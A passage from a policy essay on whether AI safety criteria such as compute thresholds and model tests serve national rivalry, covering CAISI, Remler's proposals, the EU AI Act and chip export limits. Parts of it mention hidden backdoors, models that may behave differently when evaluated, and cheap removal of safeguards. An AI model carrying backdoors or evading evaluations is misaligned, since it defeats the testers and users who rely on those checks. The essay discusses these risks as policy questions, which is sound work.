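The points are partly interchangeable. In the fighter trials, the organisers removed one advantage by using the same vulnerability model for both aircraft, and the Navy gained another by changing its equipment. Likewise, two countries could adopt the same compute threshold but treat their developers very differently through exemptions, and comparing the thresholds would not reveal the difference.

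### Capture, securitisation and protectionism

Several other terms for political influence on technical rules are easy to confuse with technopolitics. Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to regulate. If a country's largest AI developer persuaded officials to raise a threshold so that it could avoid paperwork, that would be capture, even if no foreign competitor existed. The French reactors are a different case because the CEA and EDF were both state bodies whose leaders believed they were serving the public.

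Securitisation means presenting an issue as a security threat in order to justify measures that people would otherwise resist. It depends on persuading an audience, so the evidence for it is mostly in speeches, official statements and emergency powers. The CEA, by contrast, kept quiet about the bomb while its engineers made one possible. A government could securitise AI by describing a foreign model as a national emergency, without changing any test or threshold.

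Disguised protectionism is the use of a supposed health or safety rule to shield domestic producers from foreign competition. The usual way to look for it is to compare how the rule treats similar domestic and foreign products. But a technopolitical aim does not have to involve trade. For example, a government might choose a test because it shows what a rival's military could do with a model, and apply that test equally to every company.

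The categories can overlap. A firm might lobby for a strict test of foreign models, a minister might defend the test by citing a threat, and the test might protect the firm's sales. Technopolitics refers to the means, the technical content of the rule. The other terms identify who benefits, how a government justifies its powers, or what happens to trade, and each needs its own evidence.

### The trouble with the bridges

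The most famous example in this literature, which may be wrong, comes from Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* Winner wrote that the New York planner Robert Moses had built some 200 low bridges over the Long Island parkways to keep buses from passing beneath them. This would make it harder for poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied more on buses, to reach Jones Beach.

Joerges traced the story to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, which based it on two interviews. An engineer who had worked for Moses said that Moses had told him to build low, and a planner who had measured a bridge decades later inferred the motive. Joerges found that American parkways already banned buses and other commercial vehicles, with apparently one exception, near Washington. Other roads also led to the Long Island beaches, and engineers told him that higher bridges would have cost considerably more.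 He concluded that Moses could hardly have let buses onto his parkways even if he had wanted to.

The objection weakens the bridges as an example of power built into a design, but it does not clear Moses. The engineer's testimony is some evidence against him, and Joerges accepts that Moses vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach, though his reasons are disputed. Still, Moses may have wanted to keep people out and built the bridges at the same height any parkway builder would have chosen. Under the definition used for safety criteria, such a bridge would not be bent, even though the motive behind it was bad.

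In *A Baleia e o Reator*, a later preface to the book that reprinted his essay, Winner replied that evidence of Moses's support for segregation is now widely recognised. He added that, whatever one thinks of the bridges, they can inspire people to look for political artefacts elsewhere. This is a reasonable suggestion for research, but it does not answer the point about the bus ban. A better reply might be that low bridges make a ban hard to reverse, because a later government can change a traffic rule quickly but would need years to raise 200 bridges.

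Joerges himself thinks that things get their power from authorisation, meaning the rules about who may use them and how, and only rarely from their physical form. The old American compute threshold fits this view well, since it lost its legal force when Trump revoked the executive order, although the number had not changed. Hecht's account of reactors also supports him, up to a point. Continuous fuel loading had served the CEA's plutonium programme, but by the mid-1960s EDF's engineers had found ways to make it suit their own purposes. A researcher who knew only that a reactor had this feature could not have told which aim the feature served.

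### If all design is political

A second objection is that the account is too broad. *The Radiance of France*, Hunt's review of Hecht's book, describes technopolitics as making technical decisions in light of non-technical, often political, considerations. Keeping within a budget is a non-technical consideration, so nearly every engineering decision would qualify. If every threshold is political, calling one political does not help identify an abuse.

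STS researchers can reply that "political" was never meant as an accusation. EDF's pursuit of cheap public electricity was as political as the CEA's pursuit of plutonium. Winner told Joerges that he was interested in moral issues and political choices, not theories. On that approach, showing that a designer had alternatives starts an argument about which was best. Hecht also goes well beyond saying that politics was present by identifying which parts of each reactor differed, what aim each difference served, and what the other agency would have preferred.

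How useful this view is depends on how far the researcher takes it. According to Joerges, Woolgar treats even the effects of a technology as open to interpretation. Claims like that helped provoke the "science wars" of the 1990s, heated debates between scientific realists and social critics of science. MacKenzie's book gave people plenty to think about in those debates, according to Chaudhury's *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars* (2019). If the effects of a threshold are only interpretations, nobody can show that it let through a dangerous model, and it becomes very hard to say that anyone has distorted it.

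Hecht's version avoids this because she treats the hazard as real and asks who decided how to classify it. Her approach can show that officials had a choice and whom their choice favoured. To call the resulting criterion distorted, a researcher also needs an estimate of what the hazard alone would have justified. STS does not supply that estimate, so it has to come from toxicologists, security testers and others who try to measure the danger.

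## Should safety criteria serve national strategy? The case for and against

Some officials and analysts openly want safety criteria to help their country compete, though not through faked tests. They argue that AI from a hostile state is a danger to the public, so criteria that leave out who made a model miss part of the risk. Critics reply that once criteria take rivalry into account, governments will loosen the rules for their own military, shut out foreign companies on weak evidence, and lose the chance to cooperate on dangers that every country faces.

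### What Washington asked its testers to do

In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). CAISI would still test for weapons and hacking risks alongside its strategic duties. It would also look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, and work regularly with partners including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls.

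Carvao (2025) interpreted the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The list of duties partly supports this interpretation, although the tests for weapons risks remain.

The White House went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan's introduction, which CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, describes a race for "global dominance" and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.) According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House wants CAISI to:

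- test leading AI systems for national security risks, together with their developers
- look for security holes, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems that Americans use
- assess American and adversary capabilities, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition
- study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and publish the results where appropriate.

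American models are worth testing because they are the most capable, so any dangerous capabilities they have are probably ones that adversaries will have soon. In this case, one test serves both safety and strategy without distorting the safety criteria.

Chinese models get a public evaluation for political bias, while American developers face a purchasing rule under which federal agencies should buy only from companies whose models are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". Under the plan, NIST would also delete misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risk. That change to a safety document is political, but it has little to do with China.

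In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the US economy, shaping the international environment in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. Of these, only secure deployment concerns the dangers of American models. But a slide is weak evidence of what staff work on, and CAISI also has agreements to test American models before release.

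The centre was renamed a second time in autumn 2026 because the administration changed its term for AI. President Trump said that "artificial" did not describe the technology accurately and that his administration would call it superintelligence, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). NIST kept the opening of the centre's mandate but replaced "AI" with "SI".

### Test, standardise, restrict

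Daniel Remler, who led AI policy in the office of the State Department's technology envoy and now works at CNAS, makes a detailed case for using safety criteria strategically. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 article in Just Security, he argues that the US government should test Chinese models and publish the results, turn the tests into standards, and then use the standards to justify restrictions. The argument depends on several premises, and a reader can accept some of them without the rest.

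The case for using safety criteria this way starts from the claim that the danger comes partly from the government behind a model. In *Red Lines*, a CNAS report, Remler (2026) accepts that any capable model without good safeguards is risky, but he thinks the most significant risks come from China's political system. Chinese law requires every organisation to assist state intelligence work, so in his view any company there can become an instrument of the state.

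He wants governments to measure what Chinese systems can do rather than how far they trail American ones. A system that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American system could run a better one. Capability thresholds also measure what a system can do, regardless of how it compares with others. But his six categories of security risk include "industrial dominance", which covers AI that makes China more self-sufficient or gives it an advantage in strategic industries. If a Chinese factory uses AI to catch more defects, it may take some sales from an American competitor. That makes nobody less safe, but by his definition it adds to the risk to the United States.

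Remler concedes that a company running an open-weight model on its own machines sends no data to China, but argues that the model's political slant and security weaknesses are in the weights themselves. He cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that prompts on subjects the Communist Party considers sensitive made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws.

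He next argues that an immediate ban would fail, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, and because businesses and allied governments would see a ban without published evidence as arbitrary. He therefore wants testing to come first, and complains that testers have concentrated on American models. He writes that while he was at the State Department, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then sat unpublished for months. In *Red Lines* he asks the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each Chinese release. That is long enough to run prepared automated tests, but probably too short to find a carefully hidden backdoor.

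For the standards, Remler would measure four things:

- how easily users can talk a model out of its safeguards
- how easily attackers can hijack it with hidden instructions
- whether it contains backdoors
- whether it is ideologically aligned with a foreign adversary.

Any model that passed, American or foreign, would count as safe, though he expects no Chinese model would come close. NIST cannot make such standards binding, but he points out that its guidance on protecting sensitive government information began as advice and is now a condition of defence contracts. He estimates that a robust testing operation would cost $60 million a year. The centre currently gets $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

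Three of his four measurements apply equally to every model. On the ideological one, a Chinese model fails for repeating Beijing's views, but an American model that repeated Washington's would pass.

Remler suggests imposing the restrictions through the Commerce Department's powers over foreign information technology, and he gives two precedents. In June 2024 the department banned products from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, regardless of how well they worked, because Russian law compelled the company to cooperate with the intelligence services. In January 2025 it prohibited a category of connected-vehicle technology from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. If the department treated AI like vehicles, it would use test results to help decide which models, developers and uses the rule covered.

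These precedents are hard to reconcile with the promise that any model can pass. If the department followed the Kaspersky case, test results would not matter. If it followed the vehicle rule, they would matter only for suppliers from certain countries, and an American open-weight model would stay on the market even if its safeguards were as weak as those of a model barred under the rule.

Remler proposes to answer the charge of protectionism by testing jointly with allies, as CAISI and UK AISI did for Kimi K3, and by bringing in evaluators from countries such as India, Poland and Taiwan. Other governments would catch some errors and dubious choices, though most of those he names have their own disputes with Beijing. Publishing the test questions would help more, since anyone can download the Chinese models and repeat the tests, but developers might then train their models on them.

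He is open about the competitive goal. He counts the displacement of American open-source developers among the harms of Chinese models, and he ends by urging Washington to go on the offensive with tighter chip controls and sanctions on companies that distil American models without permission.

### What the House committees found

A November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party supports Remler on how far Chinese models have spread. The committees sought documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely. Much of that use is hard to trace, because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product.

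The committees' main precedent is Huawei. In 2012 a House committee warned that equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE, threatened American networks. Small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. This is good evidence that acting late is expensive, but it does not show how much damage the equipment did.

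Some of the committees' evidence is about danger itself. They cite an American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. The committees add that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also point to break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

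Other evidence concerns market position. The committees found that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on both price and performance, and their first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". In the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), they say they want to spare American companies a choice between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. A cheap American open-weight model would solve that problem, but it would not reduce the danger to banks if it were as good at hacking as Zhipu's and its safeguards were as easy to remove.

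### The same idea in London and Beijing

Britain renamed its institute four months before the United States did. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced in February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The new name would reflect its focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) gave Parliament the same explanation in a letter ten days later.

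Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The changes he described were a new criminal misuse team and closer ties with the national security community, including the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The government said the laboratory would help assess the risks of advanced AI. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) saw the partnership as a sign that Britain was turning towards using such AI in defence, and warned that the models' security flaws could threaten national security.

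The British link between safety and sovereignty is fairly loose. The same press release announced a deal between Anthropic and the government's new Sovereign AI unit to improve public services and help the economy grow. The release did not propose tests that would favour British companies. But the government was now seeking growth from a company whose models its own institute tests, which gives the government some reason to dislike a bad result.

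Kyle promised that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). But according to Remler, its publications covered only American systems until 2026, and Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment. That imbalance may reflect which companies gave the institute access, or which models were most capable.

China ties safety to the state much more closely. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, listed six major risks from AI. The first, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), was that AI was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". Chen also named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in hacking ability, though he did not accuse anyone of using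 them against China.

Chinese regulators already test for political dangers. Remler describes 2023 rules that require generative AI to "reflect socialist core values" and let authorities see training data and model parameters. A 2025 government framework lists challenges to the existing social order among its safety risks. Remler concludes that this is political control and not safety in the Western sense.

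Remler's own proposal would also mark a model down for its politics, so the contrast is weaker than he suggests. The consequences would still be very different, because Chinese censors decide what their own citizens may read, while his test would inform buyers and might limit which companies can host a model.

### How a race can loosen the rules at home

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that talk of an arms race with China makes the United States less safe, because it persuades officials to put unreliable AI into military systems and critical infrastructure.

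They take their idea of a proper threshold from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and one of the founders of risk analysis. Starr separated measuring a risk from deciding whether to accept it. Engineers estimate how likely an accident is and whom it would harm. In a democracy, elected representatives and regulators then decide what the public will tolerate. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit similar to the ordinary risks people live with, about 100 deaths a year per million people.

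Starr also noticed that people care about how harm is distributed as well as its total. Many would think it worse for one person to lose a year to disability than for 365 people to lose a day each. He thought democracies weigh harm to individuals as well as to society, while autocracies and military organisations focus mainly on the total. Khlaaf and Myers West say the arms-race argument pushes the United States towards the autocratic approach and lets AI developers decide how much risk everybody else should bear.

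Counting strategic benefits could loosen a safety threshold without anyone announcing a lower standard. Suppose military planners would accept a targeting aid that makes one fatal error in a million uses, because they think its benefits justify that risk. If someone then adds a large benefit for staying ahead of China, the same weighing of risks and benefits might permit one fatal error in ten thousand uses, even though the software has not improved.

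Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that AI developers use terms such as "safety case" so loosely that a system can appear to meet a defence standard when it does not. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Starr's career counts against the view that a race leaves no time for such care. He helped develop the Hiroshima bomb, thought President Truman was right to use atomic weapons, and worked out his risk limits during the arms race with the Soviet Union.

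Supporters of faster adoption can reply that delay also leads to deaths if the enemy gets the better system. Remler cites reports that Anthropic's Claude helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. That figure measures speed, but not how many of the strikes hit the wrong people, which a safety threshold would limit.

A better reply is that strict tests for foreign models do not have to weaken standards for American ones. If the Pentagon applied Remler's hijacking tests to its own systems, the result would be closer to what Khlaaf and Myers West want. Their worry is realistic only if officials are strict with foreign models and lenient with American ones, and whether officials do this is an empirical question.

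### Safety as a pretext for containment

In his September article Chen also criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and called AI an "international public good". Chinese commentators make the accusation of pretext more directly. In September 2026 the magazine *Wenhua Zongheng* introduced a translation of *Red Lines*, carried in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). In their introductory note, the magazine's editors argue that the report's various "security threats" ultimately serve to lobby the American state to suppress China.

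They also argue that Chinese AI upsets American hawks because it threatens a US monopoly. The United States, they write, has long controlled much of the world's software, payment and satellite navigation systems, and has used that control as a weapon, for example by restricting services to Russia after the war in Ukraine began. The House committees' worry about dependence on Chinese models is much the same argument, with China as the supplier.

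Remler writes that DeepSeek-R1 refuses harmful hacking requests less than half as often as two American models do. The translators changed this label too, describing the requests as ones that the American side considers harmful. That would be a fair correction for some political content, but it is less convincing for the requests CAISI used in one of its tests, which included hijacking webcams and running romance frauds.

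Remler's side can answer that if a model will help a stranger break into a webcam, it is unsafe whether or not an American company profits from the warning. China's conduct also weakens the complaint. Its regulators require public-facing AI services to pass a security review before launch, and the House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

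Still, the accusation has some basis, because Remler wants tests to supply the evidence for restrictions and separately wants to make the next Chinese model harder to build. Someone with both aims has a reason to prefer tests that Chinese models fail. To show that this preference affected a particular test, a critic would need to find a better test that the evaluators rejected, or an American model that did equally badly but wasn't restricted.

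U.S. officials also make accusations of pretext. When Lutnick complained about regulation "under the guise of national security," he was objecting to restrictions on American companies. Anyone can easily make this charge against a rule they dislike, which is a good reason to ask for evidence about the rule itself.

### How compute control changed its purpose

The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes the case against on historical grounds. It traces the control of computing hardware to researchers who worried about dangerous AI in general. A 2018 report on malicious uses of AI by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and others treated compute as a key factor. According to the essay, the concern narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022, and the Biden administration began its broad controls on chip exports in October 2022.

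The essay also notes that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, supported the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington, and that several former CSET staff then helped drive the export controls from inside the government. It also cites Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. In 2017 he warned that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By late 2024 he was arguing for limits on access to chips and chipmaking equipment, so that AI would favour democracies over autocracies.

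The essayist thinks safety itself suffers most, because global guardrails can't work without China's government and companies, and controls aimed at China make them less willing to take part. The essayist attended a closed meeting in Paris in February 2025 where China presented its own network of AI safety organisations, and thought the organisations' work on testing models was advanced.

Defenders of the controls can reply that the original concern led naturally to China, because anyone who fears the misuse of powerful AI has good reason to worry about a government with a large army and a secret police. The essay maintains that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the military. Remler cites procurement records that show the Chinese military increasingly adopting AI systems, particularly those of Alibaba and DeepSeek. The analysis of those records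 comes from CSET, one of the main targets of the essay's criticism, and an army can download an open-weight model without its maker's help. Even so, the records make it harder to treat the technology as purely civilian.

In *Red Lines*, Remler goes too far in calling those who want to cooperate with Beijing "willfully ignorant" of how the party uses AI safety. Martin reports that a new version of China's AI governance framework, released the day after Chen's article, identifies "loss of control" as a core risk. Many American safety researchers share that worry, and working together on tests for loss of control would not require anyone to accept China's rules on political speech.

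### When the developer's country is part of the danger

Much of the case for strategic criteria rests on the claim that protecting the public from a hostile state's system is itself a safety aim. This is right for some dangers. If a government can secretly order a company to tamper with its model, the model carries a risk that an identical one from elsewhere would not. Treating it more strictly does not distort the safety criterion, because someone who cared only about reducing harm would do the same.

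For other dangers, the developer's country makes no difference or matters only to competition.

| Danger | Does the developer's country matter? | What a criterion aimed only at harm would do |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use an open-weight model for hacking | No, since anyone can download it | Apply the same tests to every country's models |
| A government orders a company to hide a backdoor | Yes, if the law allows such orders | Check suppliers under any such law more strictly |
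| A model repeats official propaganda | Yes, if a government dictates the content | Test for every government's propaganda |
| Businesses come to depend on a foreign model | Sometimes: a hostile supplier can cut off a hosted service, but downloaded weights keep working | Concentrate on hosted services and licence terms |
| A rival's industry becomes more productive | Yes, but only as competition | Leave it to trade or industrial policy |

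Hidden backdoors are the hardest problem for anyone who wants to rely on tests. The House committees warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. If that is true, a clean result proves little, and a regulator might reasonably judge the supplier instead, as the Commerce Department did with Kaspersky. Under that approach, however, no test could clear a Chinese model. It would be misleading to present the restriction as a standard that any model can pass, and more honest for the government to say that it is excluding a supplier it does not trust.

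### The facts in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much danger a country should accept to stay ahead. People who trust the current criteria and people who distrust them also expect to find different things in the record.

| Disputed point | What people who trust the criteria expect | What people who suspect them expect |
|---|---|---|
| How officials set the numbers | They worked from evidence of danger | They picked figures that would catch or spare particular countries |
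| Whether tests are even-handed | Chinese models do worse under the same conditions | The choice of tests, comparison models or published results makes them look worse |
| Whether danger lines shift with competition | Companies move them when they learn more about the harm | Companies relax them when a rival catches up |
| Who gains from standards | Common tests benefit everyone who uses AI | The countries that write the standards win sales and influence |
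| Whether outsiders can detect abuse | Published methods let them check | Secrecy hides the choices that matter |

The last point has become more pressing in the United States. In August 2026, Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its safety reports. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been informally asked by the White House to report to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Neither former official is reported as saying that anyone has changed a result, but without new reports outsiders have little to check. This is also a problem for Remler's plan, because he needs published tests to persuade businesses and allies that the restrictions are fair.

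## Were the compute numbers set by danger or by rivalry?

Officials have published many reasons for having a compute threshold, but very few for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. The fullest explanation is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US export rule. It justifies its number partly by danger and partly by what foreign developers already had.

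| Rule | Limit | Legal basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Defense Production Act | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US Commerce Department draft reporting rule (September 2024) | 10²⁶ | Defense Production Act | Unfinished when the order fell |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | EU power to regulate the single market | In force |
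| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | State law | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ | State law | Signed in December 2025 |
| US limits on exported chips (2022, revised 2023) | A performance score of 4,800, with lower limits for some chips | Export control law | Revised repeatedly |
| US diffusion rule (January 2025) | 10²⁶, for unpublished model weights | Export control law | Rescission announced in May 2025 |

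### The American 10²⁶

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report on "dual-use foundation models", which it defined by what they could do. Such a model performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, "national economic security" or public health. "National economic security" is a broad phrase, but the order's examples were all dangers: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control.

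The order required the commerce secretary to set technical conditions for reporting. Until those were set, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order gave no reason for choosing that number.

It set a limit a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Danger explains this well, because a specialised biology model can be risky with very little compute. It is also hard to see which country would gain from the lower limit.

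The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. This limit fits the one for models. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in:

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

At a more realistic 40% of full speed, it would take about a month. The drafters seem to have wanted to know about any cluster that could train a reportable model fairly quickly. They also seem to have rounded both limits to a power of ten.

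The same 10²⁶ threshold also applied to foreign customers of American cloud companies. The companies would have to tell the government when one of these customers trained a model that could help with malicious hacking. Until the secretary set a better test, that meant a model above 10²⁶ trained on a cluster of the size just described. This duty rested on emergency powers over foreign hacking. Suspicion of foreigners therefore affected who had to report on whom, but did not change the number.

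In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024) that kept the 10²⁶ threshold and moved the biological models to a separate survey. One of its reasons for collecting the information was openly competitive. It said that foreign governments and industries were building AI models into their defences, so American defence suppliers would have to do the same "to remain internationally competitive". The reports would help officials decide whether to stimulate the development of more models. The other reasons were to make sure that models were reliable, to protect them from attack, and to prepare for adversaries or terrorists who might use them to develop weapons.

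Strategic aims did support the reporting duty, but the competitive language may owe a lot to the duty's legal basis. The Mercatus Center, a research centre critical of the order, points out that the Defense Production Act is a Cold War law on national defence. It lets the president collect information on whether American industry can support that defence. Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, so even officials who cared only about dangerous models would have had to write about defence suppliers.

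The competitive reasons do not explain the choice of 10²⁶ either. An agency that wanted a full picture of the industry would have chosen a lower number, since defence suppliers can use smaller models too. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its limits, and that the limit for models was above "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that the paperwork would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. 10²⁶ was probably attractive because it would cover the next generation of models with almost no immediate burden.

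The draft rule also applied only to Americans and to people and organisations in the United States, so it could not have burdened a rival training its models in China.

### Europe's 10²⁵

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, so a model that meets it today may fall short in two years, even though it will be just as able to do harm. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient.

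When negotiators settled on the threshold in December 2023, the Commission said that it covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood the capabilities of models above it well enough. The threshold therefore separated the largest models of the time from the rest, as the definition requires. It also left out every European developer, including Mistral, the leading French one.

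Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had lobbied hard. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. A few weeks before the deal, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The final agreement was looser than the European Parliament had wanted and reserved the heaviest duties for models with systemic risk.

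The wish to protect European companies is therefore well documented, but its effect on the threshold is not. In *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, an account reposted by techcom.pages.dev, an EU official denied that the negotiators had particular companies in mind and said that the threshold could go up or down. Such a denial is weak evidence, but the choice of threshold gives it some support. Mistral would have been better off with 10²⁶, and negotiators could easily have argued for it because Biden had used that figure only weeks earlier. They chose a limit ten times lower, which any European company that hoped to catch up with GPT-4 could expect to cross.

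In a January 2025 document, France asked the Commission to update the threshold before the rules took effect that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). It also called for "balanced" enforcement of the AI Act and asked the EU to extend the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest technology platforms, to the whole AI industry. France probably wanted a higher threshold, and most of the companies already under the competition law are American, so the combination would have suited Mistral very well.

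But France also had a respectable technical argument. A threshold meant to mark the most advanced models has to rise as those models grow. The European threshold is therefore hard to judge by its effects, because a minister protecting a national company and an engineer following the Act's own definition could both ask to raise it.

The Commission has been slow to change the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. That order is odd if the main worry is danger, since better criteria could describe the risk more directly than compute does. It makes more sense for an office with few staff and a threshold widely considered outdated.

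In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems. The duties for the largest general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to the National Law Review, and the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. The amendment was a convenient chance to ease the burden on European developers. The Commission can still change the compute threshold on its own, without another amendment.

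### California and New York

The American threshold remained in use after the order that introduced it ended. California's legislature had already used 10²⁶ in SB 1047, a 2024 bill with much heavier duties. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have counted as a new covered model under the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

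A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the 10²⁶ threshold anyway. It counts later fine-tuning along with the original training run, and it reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue test protects start-ups from any country and has nothing to do with how dangerous a model is.

New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models distilled from larger ones, if the computing cost more than $5 million. This addressed a real weakness of compute thresholds, which can miss capable models made by distillation. Chinese developers had already been accused of distilling American models, so the clause might also have appealed to politicians worried about China. But it applied to every developer, and the danger from such models is enough to explain it.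 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

California's drafters most likely copied a number that companies, lawyers and regulators already knew. If the state had been protecting its own industry, it would have picked a higher one, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

### Limits meant to hold a rival back

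The American limits on exported chips are an example of an openly strategic threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced them in October 2022 to stop certain foreign armies and intelligence services from developing advanced weapons modelling and AI. It named China's military modernisation and mass surveillance among its concerns.

The rules give each chip a score called total processing performance. It is the number of operations the chip can carry out per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip when the controls began, can carry out 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

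312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 is just above the main limit of 4,800. A second limit covers smaller chips with high performance per square millimetre, since a buyer could otherwise get round the rule by linking many of them together. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 text, a chip with a score of only 1,600 needs a licence for any destination if its score per square millimetre is at least 5.92.

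Certain countries, including China, are subject to a lower set of limits that covers weaker chips. These limits start at a score of 2,400 for large chips that are not especially dense. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market to comply with them. The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 2,368.

The 4,800 limit only makes sense as a way to keep the best chips of the time from particular buyers. Nothing dangerous happens at that level, and the same restricted chip is legal in a Texas data centre. Officials stated this aim openly.

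These limits have changed with commercial bargaining. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China, then allowed them again after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, saying the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". That December Trump said Nvidia could also sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which scores nearly seven times as high as the H20, if the government received 25% of the revenue.

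The chips were no less useful to the Chinese army than before, but Washington had changed its view of how best to compete. Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, used to speak of a "cut line" for technology sales to China, and Phenomenal World concludes that nobody ever settled where that line was. By comparison, the 10²⁶ threshold in the safety rules has hardly been used as a strategic instrument, since it has stayed the same.

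### The diffusion rule and the open-weight exemption

In its last days in office, the Biden administration also used the 10²⁶ threshold for a strategic purpose. Its diffusion rule required a licence to export the weights (trained parameters) of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, if the model was "closed", meaning that its developer had not published the weights.

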